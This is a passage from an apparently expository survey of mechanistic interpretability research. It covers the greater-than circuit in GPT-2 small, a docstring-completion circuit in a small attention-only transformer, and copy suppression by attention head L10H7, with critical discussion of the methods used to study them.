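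Hanna and colleagues looked for an ordering of the years with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For 97 prompts, one for each start year, they plotted the input to MLP 8 at the last position along its two main directions. The years ran clockwise around the plot in order. The inputs to the other late MLPs showed the same structure. So did the output of L7H10, one of the heads that carry the year, but not the output of L7H8, a head outside the circuit. The heads need not have created the order, since the token embeddings of the years already have it, except that the years 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. On this account, the heads only have to merge that cluster with the other years and move the result to the last position.

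An order visible in a plot may still be irrelevant to the computation, so the researchers tried removing it. Ablating the dimensions found by PCA had little effect on performance. They then used LEACE, which edits a set of vectors so that no linear predictor can recover a chosen property from them. Erasing the start year from the heads' output with LEACE reduced the probability difference from 81.7% in the intact model to 64.7%.

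Hanna and colleagues call this only slightly lower, although it is a loss of about a fifth. Still, most of the behaviour survived after LEACE removed the information it targets, and they conclude that the ordered structure may not fully explain the model's ability. They do not report whether LEACE treated the year as one number or each year as its own category, and this affects how much the result shows. If the year was one number, LEACE needed to remove only one direction, and the later MLPs could still use other directions to distinguish individual years. If each year was its own category, LEACE removed many more directions, and it would be much more surprising that the behaviour survived. The result therefore counts against a mechanism that depends on one linear "size of the year" direction, but not against every use of numerical order.

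The PCA result has a similar weakness. PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, but the later MLPs may read a direction with little variance. Work on a much larger model shows that the choice of direction can matter. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". They used activation patching to look for directions that changed the model's answer. A principal component worked for some of the numbers' representations. Where none did, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have a causal effect instead of choosing it by variance.

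Qwen represents numbers along a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues found that it largely uses a single direction for each number when comparing two. One attention head copies the first number's representation to the position of the second, where the residual stream holds the sum of the two representations. MLP neurons in layer 14 then make comparisons that are valid only within limited ranges of the two numbers, and neurons in layer 15 combine these into a nearly complete comparison. Keeping 12 of these neurons at their original values considerably weakened the effect of changing the numbers.

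This makes it more plausible that GPT-2 small also uses an ordered representation that the 2023 tests missed, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 small does. The tasks also differ, since Qwen receives both numbers and only has to identify the larger, while GPT-2 small receives one number and has to adjust the logits of about a hundred possible answers based on that number.

### Re-analysing MLP 10 with transcoders

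A single neuron can respond to many unrelated things, which makes neurons awkward units for explaining a circuit. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, returned to the greater-than circuit in 2024 with different units. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP that takes the same input and learns to produce the same output. It has one hidden layer, like the MLP, but the layer is much wider, and a penalty during training keeps most of its units, called features, at zero on any given token. For an input x,

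z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

output = Σ_i z_i d_i + b

Here e_i is the encoder vector that determines when feature i is active, d_i is the decoder vector that the feature writes, and b_i and b are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The transcoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons. The three researchers trained them on 60 million tokens of OpenWebText.

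The main benefit is that connections between MLPs become easy to calculate. Apart from a scaling factor for layer normalisation, feature i in an early layer contributes z_i (d_i · e_j) to the input of feature j in a later one. Only z_i depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights alone and so describes the connection for every possible prompt. When an attention head carries the signal from another position, the contribution becomes

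A × z_i × (e_jᵀ W_OV d_i)

where A is the head's attention weight. The method takes A as given and does not explain why the head attends where it does.

The researchers found the route through L9H1 to MLP 10 by tracing the strongest paths backwards from a single greater-than prompt. They then ran 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each value of YY, and selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. The MLP 0 features most strongly connected to these through L9H1 responded most to two-digit numbers. This also held when the researchers calculated the connections from the weights alone. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

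The transcoder analysis partly agrees with the earlier circuit. Hanna and colleagues found through path patching that MLP 10 depended mainly on MLPs 8 and 9, whereas the transcoder analysis follows a direct route from L9H1 into MLP 10. Both routes can exist, but the transcoder analysis concentrated on L9H1 and did not examine how the other heads or MLP 8 contribute.

Each of the three features whose activations varied most raises the years after the start years that activate it most strongly and lowers the years before them. MLP 10 may therefore compare years, at least approximately, through a small set of features that each respond to a range of start years and raise the years after it. The neuron analysis suggested a similar pattern, but spread over many more units.

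### Are features a simpler description than neurons?

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* ranked the features and the neurons of layer 10 by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts. The researchers kept the top k of each kind, set the rest to zero, and measured the probability difference. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Performance dropped sharply at the 24th feature. Removing that feature prevented the drop, but even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

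The 24th feature is more likely to do harm indirectly, perhaps through layer normalisation or MLP 11, than by raising the logits of all years about equally, a possible explanation that the researchers suggest. They computed probabilities only over the two-digit year tokens, and adding the same amount to all of those tokens' logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, these scores are not comparable with the 81.7% of the original study, which counted the probability of every token.

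The features' advantage may also be smaller than it appears. A neuron whose activation varies a lot with the start year may have almost no effect on the answer. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their causal effect, and neurons could have performed better in a comparison that used that ranking.

A later finding raises further doubt about how different transcoder features are from neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for features that are close copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, copies were a minority of the features but were active far more often than the rest. Two thirds of the way through the models, they accounted for between 38% and 83% of all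 feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs and contributed little to how well the transcoder matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test greater-than. They studied models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, but not GPT-2, whose MLPs lack the gating step that all their models use. Their closest case study is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. They identified 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing the contributions of all 87 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

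The main text credits this drop to the copies of neurons, but the appendix reports that removing only the 63 features that closely match neurons left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24, which Shabalin and Piotrowski regard as artefacts of incomplete training, had no noticeable effect. Yet removing both groups together lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The less neuron-like features therefore seem to matter when the others are missing, much as a backup head does.

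The best layer 10 features for greater-than may also be copies of neurons, since layer 10 is a late layer and copies are common in the late layers of the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. If they are copies, the apparent advantage of transcoders on this task would mostly come from selecting neurons better. If the features instead combine several neurons, they would be a simpler description. Comparing the weights of GPT-2 small's transcoder with those of MLP 10 could settle this.

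### The circuit on other prompts

All the results so far come from sentences about the length of an event. Hanna and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 small uses the same circuit on other kinds of prompts. For prompts that still called for a two-digit number, they kept only the original circuit's connections and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The recovery figures below show how closely the circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's behavior, whether or not the model's answer is right. The examples use 32 for the number that varied, except in the last row.

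| Prompt | What GPT-2 small favours | Recovery by the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 98.8% |
| "The price of that ring ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
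| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 itself, wrongly | Other components do the work |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16" | Numbers on both sides of 32 | Other components do the work |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | Often 04, wrongly | Other components do the work |

(An appendix puts the recovery on the price prompts above 90%, which does not quite agree with the 88.9% in the main text.)

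On the rising list of years, another greater-than task, the model uses the whole original circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding these three components raised recovery from 67.8% to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also uses the greater-than circuit on some prompts where it gives the wrong answer. A war that ended in 1732 must have started in 1732 or earlier, but the model still favours later years for the start. Damaging the circuit on these prompts improves the answers. The model appears to respond to the familiar pattern of a year followed by an incomplete second year, without taking account of the words that reverse the order. The opposite failure occurs with "1732 is smaller than 17", where greater-than would give a correct answer but the model does not use the circuit and repeats 32.

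Even a list of random numbers can activate the circuit. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sequences of four-digit numbers that shared their first two digits but followed no consistent order. After a short sequence, the model mostly continued with a number larger than the last one. This preference faded as the sequences grew longer, and at 20 numbers about half of the continuations were smaller. Using path patching, they found that the greater-than circuit was responsible for this behaviour too. Increasing numbers seem to be something of a default for the model, which it gradually abandons as it sees more unordered numbers.

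### A lookup table or arithmetic?

Hanna and colleagues considered two explanations of what the circuit computes. It might be a lookup table, in which the heads deliver a token such as "32" and the MLPs retrieve a stored list of the years after it. Or it might be a more general arithmetic mechanism, in which the MLPs compare numbers by size and could do so even for numbers with no stored list.

The transfer results rule out memorised sentences as an explanation, since the circuit works for events, prices and lists and finds the relevant number in each. But these results are much weaker evidence against a lookup table, because every successful prompt uses the same small set of two-digit tokens. A table with an entry for each token would handle all of the prompts, whatever the surrounding words. It would need only about a hundred entries, which an MLP with 3,072 neurons could easily store.

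The model's failures also leave open whether the MLPs genuinely compare numbers. Hanna and colleagues count its inability to handle "less than" or an exact next number as evidence against a general mechanism, which is right if "general" means able to perform several operations. But a circuit could genuinely compare numbers and still give wrong answers if other parts of the model activated it on the wrong prompts. The confusion of "ended" with "started" shows that the model is poor at recognising when greater-than applies, but it is little evidence of how the MLPs carry out the comparison.

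The evidence from inside the MLPs is more relevant, and it leans towards a lookup table. The MLPs combine fixed output profiles in proportions that depend on the start year, which is how one would expect a network to store such a table. Attempts to show that numerical order causes the behaviour had little success. But units that respond to whole ranges of years don't fit a table with a separate entry for each token. If neighbouring years share most of their active units because their representations are similar, the model makes some use of numerical order even though it never calculates a difference.

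Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability. A sharper test would need to vary the number's representation without relying on familiar tokens. For example, researchers could insert a vector halfway between those for 30 and 40 and see whether the cutoff moves to about 35. We would expect this shift if the mechanism uses the order of the numbers, but would have no reason to expect it if the mechanism is a table of unrelated entries.

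## Docstring completion: finding the next argument name

In the greater-than circuit, attention heads pass a number to the MLPs, which compare it with the possible answers. A model without MLPs has to make any such comparison in its attention heads. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) describe an example in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Two heads in the last layer of their model find the word that should come next by matching a word in one part of a Python function with the same word in another part.

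The model is one of several small ones that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained on English text and Python code and released for others to study. It has four layers of eight heads each and was trained on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python. Heimersheim and Janiak searched the code for places where this model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model, and argument names in docstrings were the clearest example.

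### Three ways to name the next argument

A docstring is a description that a programmer writes inside a function. In one common style, each argument gets its own line, which starts with ":param" and the argument's name, and the lines follow the order of the function's definition. For example:

```
def f(self, load, size, files, last):
    """short document string

    :param load: river table
    :param size: window paper
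    :param
```

The next name should be "files". Python methods take "self" as a standard first argument, and docstrings leave it out. Heimersheim and Janiak used random words as argument names, so the model could not rely on names that often occur together in real code. The model predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

They considered three algorithms that would produce this answer:

- Matching: find the name from the previous docstring line, "size", in the definition, and predict the argument after it.
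- Line counting: in the third ":param" line, predict the third argument, whatever the other lines contain.
- Inhibition: rule out the names that have already occurred twice, much as the IOI circuit does, and prefer the earliest of the rest.

All three predict "files" for the simple prompt, so success there does not show which of them the model uses. Heimersheim and Janiak separated them by adding arguments to the definition. Suppose that the invented names "oil" and "tree" come first:

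| Algorithm | Definition: load, size, files, last | Definition: oil, tree, load, size, files, last |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | files | files |
| Line counting | files | load |
| Inhibition | files | oil |

With the longer definition, only matching gives the right answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a prompt of the same form. The prompt's arguments are "files, obj, state, size, shape, option", its docstring has covered "state" and "size", and the right answer is "shape". A random guess among the six names is right one time in six, which agrees with the 17% that Heimersheim and Janiak give as chance.

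On the longer prompts, the model's success rate fell from about 75% to 56%. Some of this drop is unsurprising because the prompts look odd and contain more wrong names. But the model probably also does worse because the longer prompts disrupt line counting, a second algorithm that helps it on ordinary docstrings. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly certain that the model uses both matching and line counting to some degree, although a brief check suggested that its line counting was less robust. Their circuit explains only the matching algorithm, which is part of how the model completes real docstrings.

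On the longer prompts, the correct name's logit exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong name by an average of 0.5, which corresponds to odds of only about 1.6 to 1. A model that ranked the names at random would have a negative average, because at least one of the several wrong names would usually rank above the correct one. The researchers identified the highest-scoring wrong name again after every intervention, because with a fixed wrong name they would have missed an intervention that made the model switch to a different wrong answer.

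The measure compares argument names with one another, so it does not capture what makes the model predict an argument name rather than, say, a bracket. Heimersheim and Janiak did not study that part of the behaviour.

### Running the example through the circuit

One part of the circuit records, at each argument in the definition, which argument came before it. At the comma after "size", L1H4 attends to "size" and writes information about that word into the residual stream. At "files", L2H0 attends to the comma and copies that information to the residual stream at "files". That stream then contains both the word "files" and a record that "size" came before it.

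Another part of the circuit brings the name from the previous docstring line to the last "param", where the model makes its prediction. At "size" in the docstring, L0H2 attends to the "param" just before it and records that token. L1H4, now working from the last "param", attends to "size" because its record matches, and copies it, as an induction head does. A later layer uses L1H4's output as a search term. If that output affected only the logits, it would make the model wrongly repeat "size".

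L3H0 and L3H6 find the next argument name. At the last "param", their queries contain "size" from the docstring, and at "files", their keys contain "size" from the definition. Because these match, the heads attend to "files" and copy it to the output. Heimersheim and Janiak call them argument mover heads, after the name movers in the IOI circuit.

| Head | Position where it writes | Position it attends to | Where later heads use its output |
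|---|---|---|---|
| L1H4 | Comma after "size" in the definition | "size" in the definition | Values of L2H0 |
| L2H0 | "files" in the definition | Comma after "size" | Keys of L3H0 and L3H6 |
| L0H2 | "size" in the docstring | The "param" before it | Keys of L1H4 |
| L1H4 | Last "param" | "size" in the docstring | Queries of L3H0 and L3H6 |
| L3H0 and L3H6 | Last "param" | "files" in the definition | None: the output goes to the logits |

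The formulas for composition show what the match requires. Leaving out layer normalisation and the other contributions to the stream, the part of L3H0's attention score that compares the two copies of "size" is

(W_OV(L1H4) x_doc)ᵀ W_QK(L3H0) (W_OV(L2H0) W_OV(L1H4) x_def)

where x_doc and x_def are the streams at "size" in the docstring and in the definition. L1H4 appears on both sides because it moves the word in both places, but the definition's copy has also passed through L2H0. The QK circuit of L3H0 must therefore recognise the same word in two different encodings. Heimersheim and Janiak inferred these connections from the heads' attention and from patching, and did not check them by multiplying out the weights.

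Each route to the answer is a chain of three heads, so three layers should be enough. In reply to a reader, the researchers attributed the three-layer model's failure to coincidence. They expected a three-layer model with more heads or a wider residual stream to learn the task, and three-layer models with MLPs do perform it.

### Tracing the words through the layers

The evidence for the circuit comes from three sets of corrupted prompts. Each replaces some of the argument names with random words and leaves the rest of the function unchanged. For each set, Heimersheim and Janiak first patched the residual stream from corrupt to clean, one position and one layer boundary at a time, to find where the information still needed for the prediction was stored. They then patched the output of each head at each position to see which heads moved that information. They also ran the experiments from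 clean to corrupt, and published the plots that contained all the information.

The residual stream results show where each word's information matters as it moves through the model:

| Word replaced | Before layer 0 | Between layers 0 and 1 | Between layers 1 and 2 | Between layers 2 and 3 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "files" in the definition | "files" | "files" | "files" | "files" | Last "param" |
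| "size" in the definition | "size" | "size" | Mainly the comma after "size" | "files" | Last "param" |
| "size" in the docstring | "size" | "size" | Last "param" | Last "param" | Last "param" |

A change between neighbouring columns means that some head in the layer between them moved the information.

In one set of prompts, a random word replaced the answer, "files", in the function definition, the only place it occurs. Patching the residual stream at that position destroyed performance at every layer boundary up to layer 3. After layer 3, patching affected performance only at the last "param", so some head in that layer must have copied the answer there. When heads were patched individually, L3H0 and L3H6 were the strongest candidates.

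The attention patterns of L3H0 and L3H6 fit this role but are far from decisive. Both heads attend to all the argument names in the definition, and only about twice as strongly to the right one as to each of the others. If the other five names received equal attention, the right name would receive two sevenths (29%) of the attention that goes to names. The heads would then copy a mixture of names in which the right one is only the largest part, which fits the small average logit difference.

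L2H3 also writes a little useful information at the last "param", but Heimersheim and Janiak did not consider it essential because it attends to all the definition's arguments without singling out the right one.

Another set of prompts kept "files" but replaced "load" and "size" in the definition, so no argument in the definition matched the docstring any more. Replacing "load" had only a small effect. The model relies mainly on the argument just before the answer and makes little use of the longer sequence "load, size".

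Information about "size" then moved in two steps. After layer 1, the most important position was the comma, although the position of "size" still mattered somewhat. After layer 2, the most important position was "files", and patching the position of "size" no longer affected the answer, even though the word can almost certainly still be read there. Patching individual heads showed that L1H4 writes at the comma and L2H0 writes at "files". Their attention patterns trace the same route backward.

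Heimersheim and Janiak call both heads fuzzy previous token heads because they spread their attention over the last few tokens, sometimes including the current one. In the same experiment, replacing the output of L2H2 with its corrupted version improved performance, so this head works against the task. It reminded the researchers of the negative heads in the IOI circuit.

The last set kept the definition unchanged and replaced "load" and "size" in the docstring. Replacing "load" made no difference. Information about "size" moved to the last "param" in layer 1, and patching L1H4 at that position greatly reduced the logit difference. L1H4 attends from there to "size", the token that followed the previous "param". It also attends weakly to "load", which followed the "param" before that.

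L3H0 and L3H6 matter in all of these experiments, but for a different reason in each. Replacing "files" changes what they copy. Replacing "size" in the definition removes the matching information from their keys, and replacing it in the docstring removes it from their queries. The patches replaced the heads' whole outputs, so the division into values, keys and queries is inferred from where the residual stream experiments located each word.

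### Position from the causal mask

In the docstring, "load" and "size" both follow a "param", so a simple induction head at the last "param" would attend to them equally. L1H4 attends much more to "size". Without this preference, the search term would mix the two names, and the argument movers would attend to "size" in the definition as well as to "files".

To test the obvious explanation, that L1H4 uses the positional embeddings to favour recent tokens, Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the embeddings of "load" and "size" in the head's input. Its attention hardly changed. The results were similar when they swapped the embeddings for the whole line, or allowed for positional information that layer 0 heads might pass on.

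The causal mask also gives a transformer positional information. It stops a token from attending to later tokens, so each position has a different number of tokens to attend to. If a head gives the same score to every token it can attend to, then at position i, counting from one, each of those tokens gets an attention weight of 1/i. The weights therefore depend on how far into the text the head is, even though it doesn't favor any position. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) derives the same uniform weights from the mask alone.

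L0H4 works in roughly this way. Its attention scores are nearly constant, with by far the most attention going to the marker that opens every prompt. Suppose that the marker always has one score and every other token has a lower one, and let r be the exponential of the second score minus the first. Then

attention to the opening marker at position i = 1 / (1 + (i − 1) r)

If r were 0.05, an invented value, the marker would receive 41% of the attention at position 30 and 34% at position 40, so L0H4 would write less of the marker's value at "size" than at "load". L1H4 can use that difference in its keys to attend more to the later of the two.

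To test whether L0H4's attention pattern determines which line L1H4 selects, Heimersheim and Janiak swapped L0H4's patterns at the two names. L1H4's preference reversed, so that it attended more to "load". Swapping the positional embeddings as well made little further difference. This is strong causal evidence that L0H4's pattern determines the selection. However, the swap exchanged entire rows of attention weights, so it does not show that only the weight on the opening marker matters. The idea that this weight falls because of the mask is based on the nearly constant scores.

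The result gives a concrete mechanism for what researchers had already suspected from the behaviour of whole models, that a transformer can infer token positions without being given them. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models without explicit positional information. With 1.3 billion parameters, such a model reached a perplexity (prediction error; lower is better) of 13.10, against 13.05 for one with learned positional embeddings. A small classifier could read a token's approximate position from the model's activations within four layers. When they trained models that attend in both directions, leaving out positional information raised the perplexity from about 4 to 147. They conjectured that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before the current one.

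*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes that a causal transformer could also work out positions from the similarity between token embeddings. It reports that nearby tokens have more similar embeddings than distant ones, even in some untrained models. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, but similarity between neighbours would not by itself explain why exchanging one head's attention patterns reverses another head's choice.

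The mask also gives away position in current models that use rotary position encoding, which is designed to make attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, write the score for a distance d as f(d). The softmax at position i, now counting from zero, then divides by

Z_i = Σ exp(f(d)) for d from 0 to i

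This sum gains a term with every position, so the attention weights depend on i even though the scores do not. If f falls quickly enough with distance, Z_i levels off and the signal fades. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position affected attention mostly within the first five tokens, where they attributed 49% to 80% of the effect to the mask. Little of the effect remained after 25 tokens.

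A head with constant scores keeps the signal for longer because its sum never levels off. This helps explain how L0H4 can still distinguish two lines some way into a function. But the signal still weakens eventually. With the same invented r, the attention to the opening marker differs by 7 percentage points between positions 30 and 40, but by only 0.2 points between positions 300 and 310. If L1H4 has no other way to tell the lines apart, it should select the latest one less reliably in a long file. This prediction could not be tested with the short prompts.

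### Two supporting heads

L0H5 and L1H2 appeared in several patching experiments but are not part of the main route. Both are duplicate token heads, which attend to the current token and to earlier copies of it.

L0H5 matters at "size" and "files" in the definition and at "size" in the docstring. Patching it changed the logit difference by as much as 1.1, more than twice the model's average score. Heimersheim and Janiak found that this effect depends little on detecting repeated names. When they forced L0H5 to attend only to the current token at every position, which prevents it from detecting repeats, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1.

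Attending to an earlier copy makes little difference because it has the same token embedding. Positional information aside, L0H5 writes the same thing either way, and in effect it gives each token a modified embedding. Where L0H5 attends fully to the token itself or to copies of it, later layers read approximately

W_E + W_OV(L0H5) W_E

instead of W_E alone. This has a consequence for methods that analyse a head by multiplying its weights with the token embeddings. If the head has learned to read the modified embeddings, a calculation based on the original ones could miss what it responds to. About three quarters of the small remaining effect came from L0H5's attention at "size" in the docstring, which influences the keys of L1H4.

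L1H2 helps reduce the argument movers' attention to the docstring. At the last "param", L3H0 attends mainly to names in the definition, but also slightly to "size" in the docstring, and copying from there would favour a wrong answer. Heimersheim and Janiak varied L1H2's attention between the opening marker and the two copies of "size". Only the attention to the marker affected performance, and changing it changed how much L3H0 attended to "size" in the docstring.

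They attribute this to the number of positions L1H2 attends to. At a name in the definition, the head divides its attention between the marker and that name. At a repeated name in the docstring, it also attends to the earlier copy, so the marker receives less attention. L3H0 and L3H6 can use this difference to distinguish the definition from the docstring.

The effects of patching L1H2 are small but consistent with this account. Patching the head at "files" in the definition lowered the logit difference by 0.20, and patching it at the docstring names lowered it by 0.12. Patching it at "load" and "size" in the definition raised the logit difference by 0.05. L1H2 seems to draw attention to every name in the definition, which helps when the name is the right answer and does slight harm when it is a wrong one.

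### Heads that patching cannot detect

L0H2 and L0H4 are essential to the proposed mechanism, but neither appears in the main patching results because patching cannot detect a head whose output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts.

All three corruptions changed only argument names. L0H2 copies information about "param" to the name after it, and L0H4 depends on the opening marker and the number of preceding tokens. "param", the marker and the token count are the same in every prompt, so a head that relies on them could be indispensable to the task and still score zero in all three experiments.

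L1H4 behaves as an induction head at the last "param", so Heimersheim and Janiak expected it to depend on a previous token head in an earlier layer. To find that head, they replaced the second "param" in a separate experiment and inspected the attention patterns of the layer 0 heads. L0H2 was important and had the right pattern, but the researchers were less confident about it than about the other heads. They found L0H4 only because they were looking for an explanation of L1H4's preference for the latest line.

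Choosing a replacement for "param" is difficult because the model treats that word specially and L0H2's attention pattern changes for certain tokens. Replacing the word therefore changes how the heads behave as well as the information they carry. The researchers encountered this problem when they used "arg", a seemingly natural equivalent. L1H4 poses a similar problem, since whether it acts as an induction head or a previous token head depends largely on the token it attends from.

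*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the same limitation in small transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit was known. An automatic search missed every component that depended only on positional embeddings until the researchers also randomised those embeddings in the corrupted prompts. Randomising them would not reveal L0H4, which gets its information from the mask. To detect this head, a comparison would need to change how many tokens come before each docstring line.

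In the example, "window" comes two tokens after "size" in the docstring, just as "files" comes two tokens after "size" in the definition, so a rule that searched for the word two places after "size" would find both. The experiments do not show what stops the argument movers from choosing "window". The logit difference does not count words from the descriptions as wrong answers, so even a model that gave "window" a very high probability would not score lower.

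### How much of the behaviour eight heads recover

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads intact: L0H2, L0H4, L0H5, L1H2, L1H4, L2H0, L3H0 and L3H6. They replaced the outputs of the other 24 with outputs from corrupted prompts. The reduced model chose the right argument in 42% of cases, compared with 56% for the full model.

Restoring L1H0 raised the success rate to 48%, and also restoring L0H1 and L2H3 raised it to 58%. Restoring more heads brought only small gains. In a separate experiment, removing only L0H0 and L2H2 from the full model raised its success rate from 56% to 72%, so those two heads normally interfere with the task.

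Since a random guess succeeds 17% of the time, a fairer measure of recovery counts only the performance above chance:

recovered share = (circuit's success rate − 17%) / (comparison model's success rate − 17%)

For the eight heads and the full model, this is (42 − 17) / (56 − 17), or 64%. The result looks rather different when the comparison is with the model that lacks the two interfering heads:

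| Heads kept intact | Success rate | Share of the full model's performance above chance | Share when the comparison model lacks L0H0 and L2H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight heads | 42% | 64% | 45% |
| The eight heads and L1H0 | 48% | 79% | 56% |
| The eight heads, L1H0, L0H1 and L2H3 | 58% | 105% | 75% |
| All 32 heads | 56% | 100% | 71% |
| All heads except L0H0 and L2H2 | 72% | 141% | 100% |

The usual measure of faithfulness compares a circuit with the full model. Excluding L0H0 and L2H2 gives the eight-head circuit an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to explaining how the model finds the answer. The circuit recovers less than half of the stronger model's performance, which agrees better with the researchers' own assessment that it recovered at most half.

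For the same reason, the 105% for eleven heads does not mean the explanation is complete. This larger circuit beats the full model only because it leaves out the heads that interfere, and it still scores 14 percentage points below the full model with those heads removed. The 72% may be slightly too high if the researchers used the same prompts to choose which two heads to remove and to measure the improvement.

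Heimersheim and Janiak used batches of only 50 prompts for their experiments, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points, and the gain from L1H0 would amount to three prompts. At this sample size, a success rate of 42% has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap between 42% and 72% is much too large to be chance, but the shares in the table are rough estimates.

The three extra heads also have no clear role in the explanation. L1H0 looks like another fuzzy previous token head, and L0H1 seems to behave somewhat like L1H2. L1H0 and L2H3 appear to matter only when most other heads are missing. L2H3 attends equally to all the arguments in the definition, so it cannot pick out the right one, but it could help the model favour the true arguments over random words from the corrupted prompts. The researchers suggested testing this by swapping "files" with another name already in the definition.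 If L2H3 copies all the arguments equally, patching its output between the two prompts should have little effect.

This test has the same limitation as the patching experiments. The replacement outputs came from other docstrings with the same structure, so a head that responds only to that structure kept working normally even when the researchers ablated it. L0H2 and L0H4 would have done so whether or not they were on the list of heads to keep. The 42% therefore depends on an unknown number of such heads and is not evidence for or against including L0H2 and L0H4 in the circuit. In their 2024 guide to activation patching, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for finding components, but corrupted prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis for confirming a circuit. By that standard, a confirming test would also have to vary the docstring's structure.

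The test also kept or replaced whole heads, so it did not check the connections between them. For example, L2H0 could influence the answer through a route other than the keys of L3H0 and L3H6, and the success rate would be the same. The researchers did not yet have software for testing individual connections. According to auto_circuit's *Docstring official*, Heimersheim later listed the exact connections in the code for *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The list has 37 connections, whereas keeping the eight heads whole leaves 464 in place. The model performed considerably worse with only the 37.

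## Copy suppression: what head L10H7 attends to and writes

The docstring circuit ends with two heads that find an earlier word and raise its logit. L10H7, in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small, also attends to an earlier word, but it lowers that word's logit. McDougall and colleagues (2023 preprint; BlackboxNLP workshop, 2024) call this copy suppression. The greater-than and docstring studies each explained a single kind of prompt, while McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. They estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

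### From "love and love" to "love and war"

The mechanism is easiest to follow on the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token is "love", which is already in the text.
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love".

The model then predicts "war". With L10H7 ablated, it predicts "love" instead, according to *All's Fair in Love and Love* (2023), a post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing that accompanies the paper. L10H7 only lowers the logit of "love", which it can do without encoding the proverb. Other components must already have made "war" a strong candidate.

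Researchers had already seen this behaviour in two other settings. Wang and colleagues called L10H7 a negative name mover head because it lowers the logit of the right answer in the IOI task. When they passed names through the OV circuits of L10H7 and L11H10 with the sign reversed, the input name was among the top five output tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads in large models that seem to do the opposite of induction. Given "Barack Obama … Barack", such an anti-induction head attends to "Obama" and makes it less likely as the next token.

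Copy suppression explains both observations without assuming that L10H7 detects names or repeated sequences. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", and in the repeated sequence, induction heads predict "Obama". L10H7 suppresses the predicted token in both cases, and it appears specialized only because different earlier heads make the prediction.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues scored attention heads on both tasks in several GPT-2 models and several models from Pythia, a family of open models of various sizes. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small on each. This makes it unlikely that L10H7's high scores on both tasks are a coincidence. It doesn't show that all anti-induction heads are copy suppressors, because the correlation leaves out heads that suppress tokens in only one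 of the tasks.

### Does the head recognise false statements?

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 small on false statements, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false word in 96% of 10,000 prompts. L10H7 attended to that word and contributed −1.13 to its logit. It supplied 33% of all the contributions in the network that favoured the true word over the false one, and L11H10 supplied 37%. When both heads' attention to the false word was multiplied by five, the true word beat the false one in about half of the prompts, up from 4%.

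The heads suppress a repeated word whether or not it is true. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads detect falsehoods by putting the true word in the first sentence, so that the model only had to repeat a fact. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening them should have done little harm, but the share of correct answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten.

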